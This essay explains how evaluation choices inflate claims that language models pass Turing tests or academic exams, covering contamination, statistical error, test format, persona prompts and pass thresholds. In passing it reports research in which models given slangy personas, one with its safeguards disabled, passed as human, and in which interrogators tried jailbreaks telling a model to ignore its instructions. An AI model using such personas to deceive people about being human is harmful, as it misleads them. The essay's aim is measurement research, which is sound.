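# How Evaluation Practices Inflate Claims That Language Models Pass the Turing Test or Academic Exams

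## How Turing test results and exam scores are produced

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Because they answer in ordinary language, people can give them tests designed for humans, and two kinds of result have drawn particular attention. One is the report that a model has passed the Turing test, meaning roughly that people who exchanged typed messages with it took it for a human. The other is the report that a model scored like a strong student on an academic or professional exam. Both results are summarized in a single number or a word such as "passed", but they depend on many decisions by whoever ran the test, and some of those decisions can inflate the result.

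### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game for three players. A man (A) and a woman (B) are hidden from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator asks them written questions, then decides whether "X is A and Y is B" or the reverse. The man tries to cause a wrong decision, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then has a machine take the man's part and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes part B, so the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human. This is the version most people now have in mind. Turing called the hidden players "witnesses", a term researchers still use.

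A single verdict proves very little, since an interrogator who flips a coin is right half the time. Turing imagined using many interrogators and recording how often they identified the players correctly, so the result was a rate. He predicted that average interrogators would eventually be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, but otherwise specified little about the procedure. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that he never meant to specify one. On this reading, the game is a thought experiment that Turing varied freely to answer particular critics, and practical contests became established only in the 1990s. Anyone who runs a Turing test today has to supply the missing rules, including who judges, for how long, and what the witnesses are told.

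### From an exam question to a headline

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. In post-training, developers shape its answers, for instance by rewarding the ones that human raters prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes both stages for GPT-4. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, but its exam results set the pattern for many later claims. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, which suggests that its exam knowledge came mostly from the pre-training text. That text can also contain the exam questions themselves, a problem called contamination.

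The report's appendix gives enough detail to trace a single question from start to finish, such as a multiple-choice question from the quantitative part of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study.

The first step is to choose the questions. OpenAI took its exams from the most recent publicly available official papers or from practice books it bought. For most multiple-choice sections, it found two exams, adjusted its method on one, and ran the other once for the final score. A fixed set of questions with a scoring rule becomes a benchmark when people use it to compare models.

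The model next receives the prompt, the text it is to respond to. OpenAI's prompt opened with questions from a similar exam, along with sample explanations and answers, followed by the real question. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation. In most runs, software took the letter of the chosen option straight from that explanation. In others, it prompted the model for the letter in a separate step, because of a mismatch in the code that OpenAI noticed only afterwards and thought unimportant.

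Evaluators grade multiple-choice answers by comparing the chosen letters with an answer key. Essays require judgment, so OpenAI hired one or two experienced human graders. Many evaluators now use a second language model, called a model grader, instead.

Evaluators then convert the marks into a score. For the GRE, OpenAI multiplied the share of correct answers by 40 and added 130. GPT-4's 82.5% correct therefore became a reported score of 163, which is at about the 80th percentile in published score distributions for human candidates. Finally, evaluators choose which results to headline. OpenAI had more than thirty exam results to choose from, and in its report's summary it highlighted the bar exam, the qualifying exam for American lawyers, placing GPT-4 "around the top 10% of test takers" on a simulated version.

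Other testers fill in the same steps differently, even for a simple test. The research group Epoch AI compared four software packages that run GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Each package used a different prompt, and only two told the model to think step by step. The packages also differed in temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, Epoch AI could not rule out that this difference was due to chance.

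### Luck, and how to measure it

Chance affects results in two places, most obviously in the model's answer. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different pick early in a calculation can lead to a different final answer. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software take the most probable token every time, which ought to remove chance from the answer.

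In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which one model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and a server's order depends on how many other users' requests it is handling. Occasionally, this tiny difference changes which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks. When the researchers forced a fixed order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

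Some commercial models do not let the tester set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 was one of them, but three runs of the paper's software-testing task all gave success rates close to 96%. The average can stay nearly the same even when individual answers vary a good deal.

The other place for luck is the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the examiner might have asked. Give each correct answer one mark and each wrong answer none. The score, p, is then the average of the marks over n questions, and the standard error, which measures how far such an average typically strays from the average over the whole pool, is

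√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model gets 60% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. A model with a true rate of 52% or 68% could plausibly have got the same score. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many questions.

Running the same test again does not remove this uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if each model repeated its own answers on every run, the two-question gap would not show which model is better, because another hundred questions could easily reverse it. Repeated runs do reduce the uncertainty caused by randomness in the answers. In Miller's example, where questions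 are spread evenly from very easy to very hard, asking each question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

The formula also assumes that questions are independent, but exam questions often aren't. A model tends to do well or badly on all ten questions about one reading passage. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. The same problem applies to Turing tests, where p is the share of verdicts that name the machine as the human and n is the number of games. Eight verdicts from one player probably lean the same way, so they provide less information than eight verdicts from eight people.

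Published rankings often ignore statistical uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for calculating it, re-examines one public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

### Three kinds of inflation

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a benchmark score as the sum of the model's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. Noise can lower a score as easily as raise it, but inflation only raises it. A longer test reduces the noise but can leave the bias unchanged. Scores can be biased upward, or accurate scores misread, in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

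A reported result may be wrong because, for example, a grader accepts answers that it should reject, or a model with internet access looks up the solutions during the test. Errors can also lower a model's score. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, at 40% or more, and a faulty problem can make a model lose a mark that it deserved. Correcting the result requires marking the answers again or running the same test properly.

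Epoch AI compared the published GPQA-Diamond scores of eight leading models, each from a different developer, with its own runs and found no significant differences. GPT-5, for example, had a published score of 85.7% and got 84.5% in Epoch AI's run. This is decent evidence against gross misreporting, though only for one benchmark. Six of the eight published scores were slightly higher than Epoch AI's, but the standard errors were two to three points, so the comparison could not have detected small exaggerations.

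Alternatively, the number may be right for these questions but not for similar ones. A student who has memorised last year's paper can score 95% on it and still fail this year's. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Most people who quote a score mean generalized accuracy. Only new questions can reveal a gap between the two. Marking the answers again can't, because every mark is already correct. The standard error can't either, because its calculation assumes that the test questions are a fair sample of the wider set, and questions that a model has seen in training are not. The gap doesn't matter for some tests, such as the driving theory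 test that Wang mentions, where the authorities publish the questions so that candidates will learn them.

Finally, the number may be right, and hold up on similar questions, while the headline overstates what it shows. Correcting such a headline requires a narrower claim, not a new experiment. Specialists distinguish construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, from external validity, which is whether results under test conditions carry over to the world outside. The report that put GPT-4 in the top 10% on the bar exam also gave it 2 out of 5 on the AP English Literature exam, which American students take at the end of secondary school, and placed it below the 5th percentile of competitors on the programming site Codeforces. "Scores like a top student" was therefore true of some exams and false of others. OpenAI itself wrote that the model was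 less capable than humans "in many real-world scenarios". With the Turing test, the usual overstatement is to go from "interrogators could not tell" to "the machine thinks", although Turing had put the game in place of that question because he found the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

A single claim can have all three problems at once, which is one reason disputes about test results are hard to resolve. One side may be right that the score was calculated correctly, while the other may also be right that the score doesn't support the headline claim.

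### What a retest has to hold constant

Suppose a model scores 90% on a published exam and 70% on new questions written by a sceptic. The lower score counts against the original claim only if the new questions are about as hard as the old ones and everything else stayed the same. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists what testers should record so that others can repeat their work: the model version, the company serving the model, the prompts, the settings, the scoring method and the exact code.

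The model version matters most and is easy to lose track of. A product name covers a series of snapshots, or saved states of a model, that can behave differently. OpenAI used three snapshots to produce GPT-4's exam results: one from March 1, 2023 for most multiple-choice questions, an unfinished one from February 23 for written answers, and one from December 2022 for a biology olympiad. If a retest uses a later snapshot, nobody can tell whether a changed score reflects the stricter test or the changed model. For the same reason, one model's retest result is not evidence about an older or newer model, so a newer model's success on a hard retest does not confirm an older model's doubtful score.

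The company that runs a model can also affect its score, at least for models that anyone may download and run. In Epoch AI's trials, some companies returned empty or truncated answers, which counted as wrong. One company did not receive the instruction about how much the model should reason, so the low, medium and high settings performed alike.

The international network wants graders and scoring rules to stay identical in every comparison but allows more freedom with prompts, because testers learn little about what a model can do from a prompt that suits it badly. Differences in prompts can mislead sceptics as well as enthusiasts. If the original testers never published their prompt and the retester uses a cruder one, the score may drop for that reason alone. Testers have few settled conventions to follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes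 consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

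## How the format of a Turing test changes the result

The same percentage of "human" verdicts means different things in two-party and three-party Turing tests. In a two-party test, the interrogator questions one witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine. In a three-party test, the interrogator questions a human and a machine side by side and has to pick out the human. Turing's 1950 game had three parties, and in 1952 he added a two-party version with a jury asking the questions.

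### One witness or two

*Human or Not?*, an online game that Jannai and colleagues ran in 2023, was a two-party test with more than 1.5 million players. Players chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a chatbot, taking strict turns and keeping their messages short, and then guessed which it was (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, 2026). They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot. The designers had given the bots backstories, slang and deliberate imperfections, and had made some of them leave mid-game.

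Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported two smaller two-party tests in 2024, each with a five-minute limit. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the earlier test, interrogators took GPT-4 with the best prompt for a human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In the later test, Jones and Bergen told the model to play a young person who wrote very briefly, used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) gives the results as rates of correct identification, which imply that interrogators took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of games, real people in 67%, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 22%.

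Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 had passed a two-party test because interrogators judged it human 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. But the interrogators tended to answer "human", and did so more often, about 67% of the time, when the witness was a person. A three-party test cancels out that general tendency because the interrogator must choose one witness as the human. Suppose an interrogator judged each witness separately at those two-party rates, picked whichever one seemed human, and guessed when both or neither did. The machine would win outright in 0.54 × 0.33, or about 18%, of games and win half of the 51% that were ties, for a total of just under 44%. So a machine that scores slightly above chance in a two-party test can score below chance in a three-party test, even before the interrogator gains anything from comparing the witnesses' answers.

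Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, also expect interrogators to benefit from having two witnesses to compare. They can compare the machine's answer with a real person's instead of relying, as in a two-party test, on a mental picture of how people write. They add that the three-party interrogator knows exactly how many humans are present, whereas someone in a two-party test might wrongly assume that nearly all the witnesses are machines.

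There is some evidence on both points from a very large set of experiments by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a preprint whose journal version, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. In one experiment, judges read finished conversations and decided whether the speakers were human. Telling the judges beforehand that half the responses came from humans made no significant difference, so ignorance of the proportions probably matters little. Comparison looks more important. Judges took Blenderbot, an older chatbot, for a human 67% of the time when it was talking to another machine, but only 49% of the time when it was talking to a person. (The bot may also have written differently to people, so this isn't clean proof.)

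Across all the models in that experiment, judges averaged 57% correct. Zhang and colleagues then built a live three-party test on a phone app, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the judges were right every time. The improvement cannot all be attributed to the third player, because the live judges also chose their own topics and could set traps. GPT-3.5 also sometimes refused a question by saying it was an AI, and its answers still differed from people's in length and timing despite efforts to match them. When the researchers replaced it with Meta's Llama-3-70B, with its safeguards disabled, 28 judges made some mistakes across 188 new games.

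### The 2026 three-party test

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 San Diego psychology students, who received course credit, and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a human and a machine on a split screen, sending the first message in each chat. After up to five minutes, the interrogator chose which one was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Messages could not exceed 300 characters. The software delayed each machine reply according to the length of the messages, because an instant answer would have revealed the machine.

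The experiment produced 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played under two sets of instructions, one with a persona and one without. The persona prompt gives the model a human character and a writing style to imitate. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, played without a persona, and ELIZA was included to check that interrogators were paying attention. The results are win rates, the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

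| Machine witness | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators picked it as the human over the real person in nearly three out of four games. Its rate was significantly above 50% among both Prolific participants and students. Prolific participants picked LLaMa with the persona more than half the time, but its rate among students was not significantly different from 50%.

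Every machine in the test did worse against the students than against the Prolific group. LLaMa with the persona scored 19 points lower, which took it from above 50% to below. The questions players asked could explain part of the gap. The students asked more logic and mathematics questions, while the Prolific group asked more about emotions and tried more often to get witnesses to say something taboo. But students were more accurate with every approach except one, so the choice of questions can't fully explain the gap. Jones and Bergen suggest that common ground helped the students, since two students at one university can test each other on campus lunch spots or current slang.

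The study can't establish whether students were better than Prolific members at spotting machines, because all participants alternated between interrogator and witness. Switching from students to Prolific members therefore changed the human witnesses as well as the interrogators. The students averaged 21 years of age and the Prolific group 39, and the students may also have been easier to recognize as human.

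### What the model is told

The instructions had a bigger effect than the choice of interrogators. GPT-4.5's win rate was 37 percentage points higher when it was told to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without the persona, the model was still told that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. Its prompt also included the rules, details of the chat interface and recent news from after its training, as well as the current psychology courses for the test with students. Even with this information, GPT-4.5 without the persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

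In 2014 the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot modelled on a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Temtsin and colleagues note the suspicion that judges made allowances for Eugene's limited conversation, and they see a strong resemblance between Eugene and the slangy young character in the 2024 two-party test. An offhand character helps a machine avoid detection, since shrugging off a question is normal for a teenager. That isn't enough by itself in a three-party game. Jones and Bergen point out that the machine has to seem more human than its human competitor, and must do so in half the games just to draw level.

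Jones and Bergen chose the persona and the two models because they performed best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven language models. Choosing the best performers this way inflates their first scores. If ten prompts all have a true win rate of 50% and each is tested in 50 games, the highest observed win rate will average about 61% through luck alone. Jones and Bergen filed their hypotheses in advance and measured the chosen witnesses in separate games with participants recruited for the purpose, so the luck of the exploratory round did not carry over into the 73%.

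Because of the selection, though, the 73% is a fair estimate only for one strong pairing of model and prompt under these conditions. It doesn't measure how a typical prompt would have done, and the authors ask how far their results depend on this one.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona doesn't undermine the claim that the models passed. Every AI system needs instructions of some kind, they say, including ELIZA, whose rules a person wrote. A language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model, which would then need no prompt, and that this wouldn't lead to a substantively different conclusion.

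A model clearly needs some prompt, but the models without a persona had one that stated the goal outright, and they lost most of their games. The argument from training seems weaker, since training would only move the human guidance to an earlier stage. Jones and Bergen concede much of this, writing that even very capable models could not easily infer which behaviour would look human. In UC San Diego's account of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen distinguishes the ability to appear human-like, which the models have, from the ability to work out what that requires, which they may lack.

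The 73% is the relevant figure for questions about online deception, because a fraudster can write a persona prompt as easily as a psychologist can. The 36% comes closer to measuring how well GPT-4.5 understood human conversation unaided.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, partly removed their own influence on the prompt by asking the model to suggest one. They told it that they were organizing a Turing test as part of a study of language and culture and wanted a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The model proposed a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35, chatting casually, who sometimes hesitates, forgets details or dodges a question. The prompt included warnings against lists, textbook structure, balanced argument and constant friendly agreement. The San Diego researchers had arrived at a similar prompt by trial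 and error. A later model could therefore describe how to appear human when asked, although by 2026 its training text may well have included published descriptions of successful personas.

Segersven and Henttonen added one instruction, to keep each answer about as long as the human's. This removes a cue that can be very strong. Di Maio and colleagues had 17 people and several small language models chat for three minutes in rooms of four. The humans averaged 5.3 words per message, and the models more than three times as many. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that matching the lengths may have helped their model, but reasonably argue that an interrogator who counts words is not testing whether the machine can pass as a Finn.

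### Five minutes, fifteen minutes, no limit

Jones and Bergen ran another preregistered experiment to address the objection that five minutes, the game length behind the 73% result, is too short. In it, 205 Prolific participants played 396 games that all ran for the full fifteen minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then, and was given the same persona prompt. GPT-5's win rate was 59%, LLaMa's 56% and ELIZA's 17%.

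The win rates of 76% among Prolific participants in five-minute games and 59% in fifteen-minute games come from different models, so the drop can't be attributed to the extra ten minutes alone. LLaMa played under both limits, and its win rate among Prolific participants fell from 65% to 56%. The standard error of that difference is nearly six points, so the fall could be real but could easily be chance. In the five-minute games, interrogators were somewhat more accurate against LLaMa when a game ran longer, but less accurate against ELIZA. In the fifteen-minute games, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy. Extra time may help interrogators a little, but none of these results suggest that it would have reversed the outcome.

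Temtsin and colleagues removed the limit and got what looks like the opposite result. They tried to follow Turing's instructions as closely as they could. They brought participants to the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, put interrogators and human witnesses in separate rooms, and let each interrogator practise with a dummy chatbot before the game. They excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments from the human-against-machine games because Turing had said in 1952 that the questioners should not be experts on machines. Of the 37 interrogators, 36 identified the machine, which was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model released in 2023.

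Temtsin and colleagues also ran the same number of trials of Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and only 16 of 37 interrogators identified the man. Evidently people could fool interrogators under these rules, while GPT-4-Turbo could not. The researchers take this as evidence that earlier claims of success were based on loose procedures, and they criticize the five-minute limit in particular.

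In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a three-party test in Finland, also with no time limit. Thirty-six participants played in Finnish over the internet, in games lasting between 30 and 100 minutes. The interrogator's questions went to a human and to ChatGPT 5.2, and both answers appeared at the same moment so that response speed could not reveal which was the machine. After at least three questions, the interrogator gave a final verdict. Seventeen were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The researchers had expected the model to do worse because Finnish is thinly represented in training data and its spoken form differs greatly from the written standard. The sample is small enough that the test could have missed a modest ability to spot the machine, but not an ability like the one in New Zealand.

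| Test | Machine and its instructions | Players | Time | Verdicts for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, main test | GPT-4.5, slangy persona by researchers | US students and Prolific members, online | up to 5 minutes | 185 of 254 |
| Jones and Bergen, longer test | GPT-5, same persona | Prolific members, online | 15 minutes | 89 of 150 |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, formal persona by researchers | people at a New Zealand university, on site | no limit, average 14 minutes | 1 of 37 |
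| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, casual persona by the model | volunteers in Finland, online | no limit, 30 to 100 minutes | 16 of 36, with 3 undecided |

Strict timing alone does not seem to explain why the machine in New Zealand was exposed, since the machine in Finland also faced strict timing and was not. The model, prompt, players and time all changed from one test to the next, so comparing any two of these rows cannot show which change mattered.

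The prompts may help explain why the results differed. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student at their university and to "answer in formal language for up to two sentences". They also asked it to make frequent human-style grammatical errors, an unusual combination for a student. They told it to pause before answering to simulate typing, which a program that only produces text cannot do unless other software adds the delay. The prompts for the San Diego persona and the one from Finland both called for casual writing.

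The result also depends on the model. In the five-minute San Diego test, GPT-4o without a persona had a win rate of 21%, so a short time limit is not enough for a model of that generation to pass with a plain prompt. Jones and Bergen mention another three-party test of an older model, ChatGPT-4, in which detection also exceeded 90%.

Temtsin and colleagues looked for an effect of game duration on accuracy and found none. This fits badly with their criticism of short games, but it isn't strong evidence against it, because interrogators gave only one wrong verdict in 37 machine games, leaving almost no variation for duration to explain. Interrogators also decided when to stop, so the long games may have been the difficult ones. The man-and-woman games, where people did poorly, averaged 24 minutes, compared with 14 for the machine games. Zhang and colleagues did see detection improve with the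 number of exchanges in their test with Llama-3-70B. Isolating the effect of duration would require using one model with one prompt and randomly assigning players to short or long games.

### The human on the other side

A win rate compares the machine with particular people, and those people can play badly. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, which means they rejected a real person in each of those games. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which real people often don't fit. They wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well if they had also received instructions to act like an introverted 19-year-old and use slang.

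Readers of ordinary conversation also fail to recognise people as human. In the offline experiment by Zhang and colleagues, judges labelled conversations between two people as human only 64% of the time. People in the group chats typed five words at a time, which gives an interrogator very little evidence.

In one exchange from the Finnish test, an interrogator mistook the model for the human because it used slang and left out a comma. The interrogator had asked both witnesses what advice they would give their 10-year-old selves. The model said the child shouldn't stress about what others think and should do the things they like, even embarrassing ones. The human, writing in tidier Finnish, recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18.

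In a different game, Wellyanto and colleagues varied the human competitor while keeping the machine the same. They built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's messages, and had the author's friends and colleagues act as interrogators. The system won 7 of 10 rounds against another friend who was also imitating the author, and 7 of 20 against the author in person. With so few rounds, neither rate differs reliably from chance, but the system did better against the imitator, as one would expect if how human a machine seems depends on its competitor.

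The human witnesses' goal may also affect the result. In another round of live games with GPT-3.5, Zhang and colleagues asked the witnesses to imitate a machine instead of helping the interrogator. Interrogators still told the humans and GPT-3.5 apart every time, which suggests that people were no better at imitating GPT-3.5 than it was at imitating them.

### What interrogators ask, and what misleads them

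Turing's sample questions included arithmetic, chess and poetry, but modern interrogators mostly make small talk. Jones and Bergen sorted the five-minute games by what the interrogator tried, allowing several labels per game. Interrogators asked about daily activities or personal details in 61% of games and probed opinions, feelings or humour in 50%. They asked whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

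Interrogators did best when they wrote something bizarre, such as nonsense, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions (for instance by telling it to ignore them). They did worst when they asked about the weather or what it is like to be human. Models are trained on a lot of text about love and the feeling of wind on one's face, so such questions may be among the easiest for them. Interrogators rarely used the most successful approaches, however, and it isn't clear whether the approaches themselves helped or whether sharper interrogators happened to use them.

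Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing style of writing (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). Some cited only a feeling. The most accurate verdicts were based on how a witness handled questions, or on the witness not knowing something that any AI would know. A machine therefore does better by hiding what it knows, which is awkward for a test of intelligence. Similar reasoning helped ELIZA. Some interrogators judged it human because it was sarcastic or rude, and they did not believe an AI would be.

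Segersven and Henttonen scored interrogators' accuracy as correct verdicts minus wrong ones, divided by all verdicts including the undecided, so 0 means chance and 1 means always right. Over the 178 questions in their test, interrogators who judged by language did worse than chance, scoring −0.35. Those who looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, scored 0.14, and those who probed for known weaknesses of language models scored 0.29, though on only 24 questions. In 23 cases, interrogators named colloquial Finnish as proof of a human. Two of those verdicts were right, six were undecided and 15 were wrong.

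In earlier imitation games between people, language was the most reliable cue because outsiders got the local idiom wrong. The interrogators here trusted the same cue, which is useful for spotting human outsiders but out of date for machines. The result of a Turing test therefore depends partly on what interrogators believe AI can do, and those beliefs change over time. The same model with the same prompt could do worse in a few years, once people no longer take slang as evidence that they are talking to a human.

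### Would better interrogators do better?

Most of these interrogators were students or members of the public with no training and nothing to gain from being right. Familiarity with language models alone doesn't seem to help. In the San Diego experiments, neither how much people said they knew about the models nor how often they used chatbots predicted their accuracy.

Professional expertise may help judges tell machines from humans. Zhang and colleagues gave their language tests to 33 AI experts, who recognized machine-written responses more often than other judges did but were no better at recognizing human ones. Judges who practised with feedback on each answer improved slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. However, these judges all evaluated finished material, and an expert who could ask questions would have more ways to use their knowledge.

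Payment may also affect the result. In games played only by humans, Wellyanto and colleagues paid the interrogator and the real target five dollars each for a correct verdict, and the impersonator ten dollars for a wrong one, so every player had a reason to try. Jones and Bergen list incentives, practice with feedback and expert interrogators among the variations that still need testing in their format.

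The San Diego transcripts contained evidence that the interrogators missed. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) had computer programs pick the conversation with the human witness in each of 557 pairs from the five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right in 89% of pairs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%. The interrogators had been right in 55%.

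The persona prompt reduced Claude's accuracy at identifying machines from 96% to 59%, and the human interrogators' from 69% to 40%. GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in word choice, was about as accurate with the persona as without it. It had trouble only with ELIZA, which is not a language model and which Claude identified every time. The programs had an advantage over the original interrogators because the best of them came out after the models they were judging and may have been trained on text those models wrote. Even so, GPT-4.5's messages contained detectable signs of its persona, and most of the people reading them missed those signs.

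## What counts as passing a Turing test

Whether a win rate counts as a pass depends on the threshold, and researchers have used at least four. The lowest is fooling 30% of interrogators. Many recent studies instead require that interrogators be right no more often than chance. Under a third threshold, the machine passes if it fools interrogators as often as a man pretending to be a woman does. A fourth requires interrogators to pick the machine as the human over a real person significantly more than half the time.

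In many cases, whether a system passes depends on the threshold used. In the San Diego experiments, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 36% of its games, which clears a 30% threshold but is well below chance. Even ELIZA came within three points of 30% among the Prolific participants.

### Where the 30% comes from

Turing predicted in 1950 that computers would be good enough at the imitation game in about fifty years that average interrogators, given five minutes for their questions, would pick correctly at most 70% of the time. The computer would therefore fool them at least 30% of the time. He presented this as a conjecture, beginning the sentence with "I believe" and introducing the passage as "my own beliefs in the matter". In the same paragraph, he defends publishing conjectures as long as readers can tell them from proved facts. His criterion, given eight pages earlier, has no percentage or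 time limit. It requires the interrogator to "decide wrongly as often" when a machine plays as when the players are a man and a woman.

Two remarks Turing made in 1952 suggest different thresholds for passing. Temtsin and colleagues quote him as saying that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed, which makes little sense if he thought fooling 30% of interrogators around 2000 would be a pass. But he also said that the machine had to fool "a considerable portion" of a jury, which could well be less than half.

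Warwick and Shah (2015) give the main defence of the 30% mark in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*. They concede that Turing's sentence reads more like a prediction, but argue that he gave figures for the game nowhere else. Organisers do need a figure, but they can get one from Turing's own criterion by running the man-and-woman game and counting how often the man fools the interrogator. When Temtsin and colleagues did this in New Zealand, the men fooled 57% of interrogators, so a machine that fools a third of its interrogators falls far short of passing by that standard.

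### Eugene Goostman

On June 7, 2014, the 60th anniversary of Turing's death, the University of Reading held a Turing test competition at the Royal Society in London. Slate (2014) reported that one entrant, Eugene Goostman, a chatbot with the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 10 of 30 interrogators in five-minute conversations. The university announced that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time, a result that Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah defended. Kurzweil (2014), in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, quotes Warwick's argument that it was the first. Warwick said that others had used the name for similar contests, but that this one had more simultaneous comparisons, independent verification and no restrictions on the conversation.

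Each interrogator chatted with a human and a program side by side and knew that there was one of each, but the score sheet let them mark each witness separately as human, machine or unsure. The competition therefore used the three-party format without its main advantage, which is that the interrogator has to choose. In one of Goostman's ten successes, the interrogator was an expert on robotics. When the interrogator asked for its weight, Goostman replied that its grandfather had taught it never to volunteer information, and then asked where the interrogator was from. The human competitor gave short, dull answers, and the interrogator marked both as human.

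Warwick and Shah also count "unsure" as a point for the machine. Their example is another entrant, Cleverbot, which sent nothing during one conversation because of a technical fault. The interrogator typed "silence is golden", among other things, got no reply, and chose "unsure". Warwick and Shah accept that a machine could pass by staying silent, or even while switched off. This result depends heavily on their scoring rule, though they present it as a quirk of Turing's test.

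With 30 verdicts, the 95% interval around Goostman's 33% runs from about 16% to 50%, and two fewer successes would have put it below the 30% mark. Warwick and Shah think a jury of twelve interrogators is enough. But a program with a true rate of only 20% would fool at least four out of twelve about one time in five, and the chance that at least one program does so rises with the number of entrants.

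The Turing scholar Jack Copeland objected at the time, in HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, that the organisers had confused Turing's prediction with his definition of a pass. Copeland agreed that the prediction had come true, a few years late. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) suggests that ELIZA had arguably fulfilled it decades earlier. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements back into questions and adding stock phrases, and Goostman relied on similar tricks. The later San Diego figures don't quite support this suggestion, since ELIZA won 23% of its games there, but they do show that simple tricks can get a program close to 30%.

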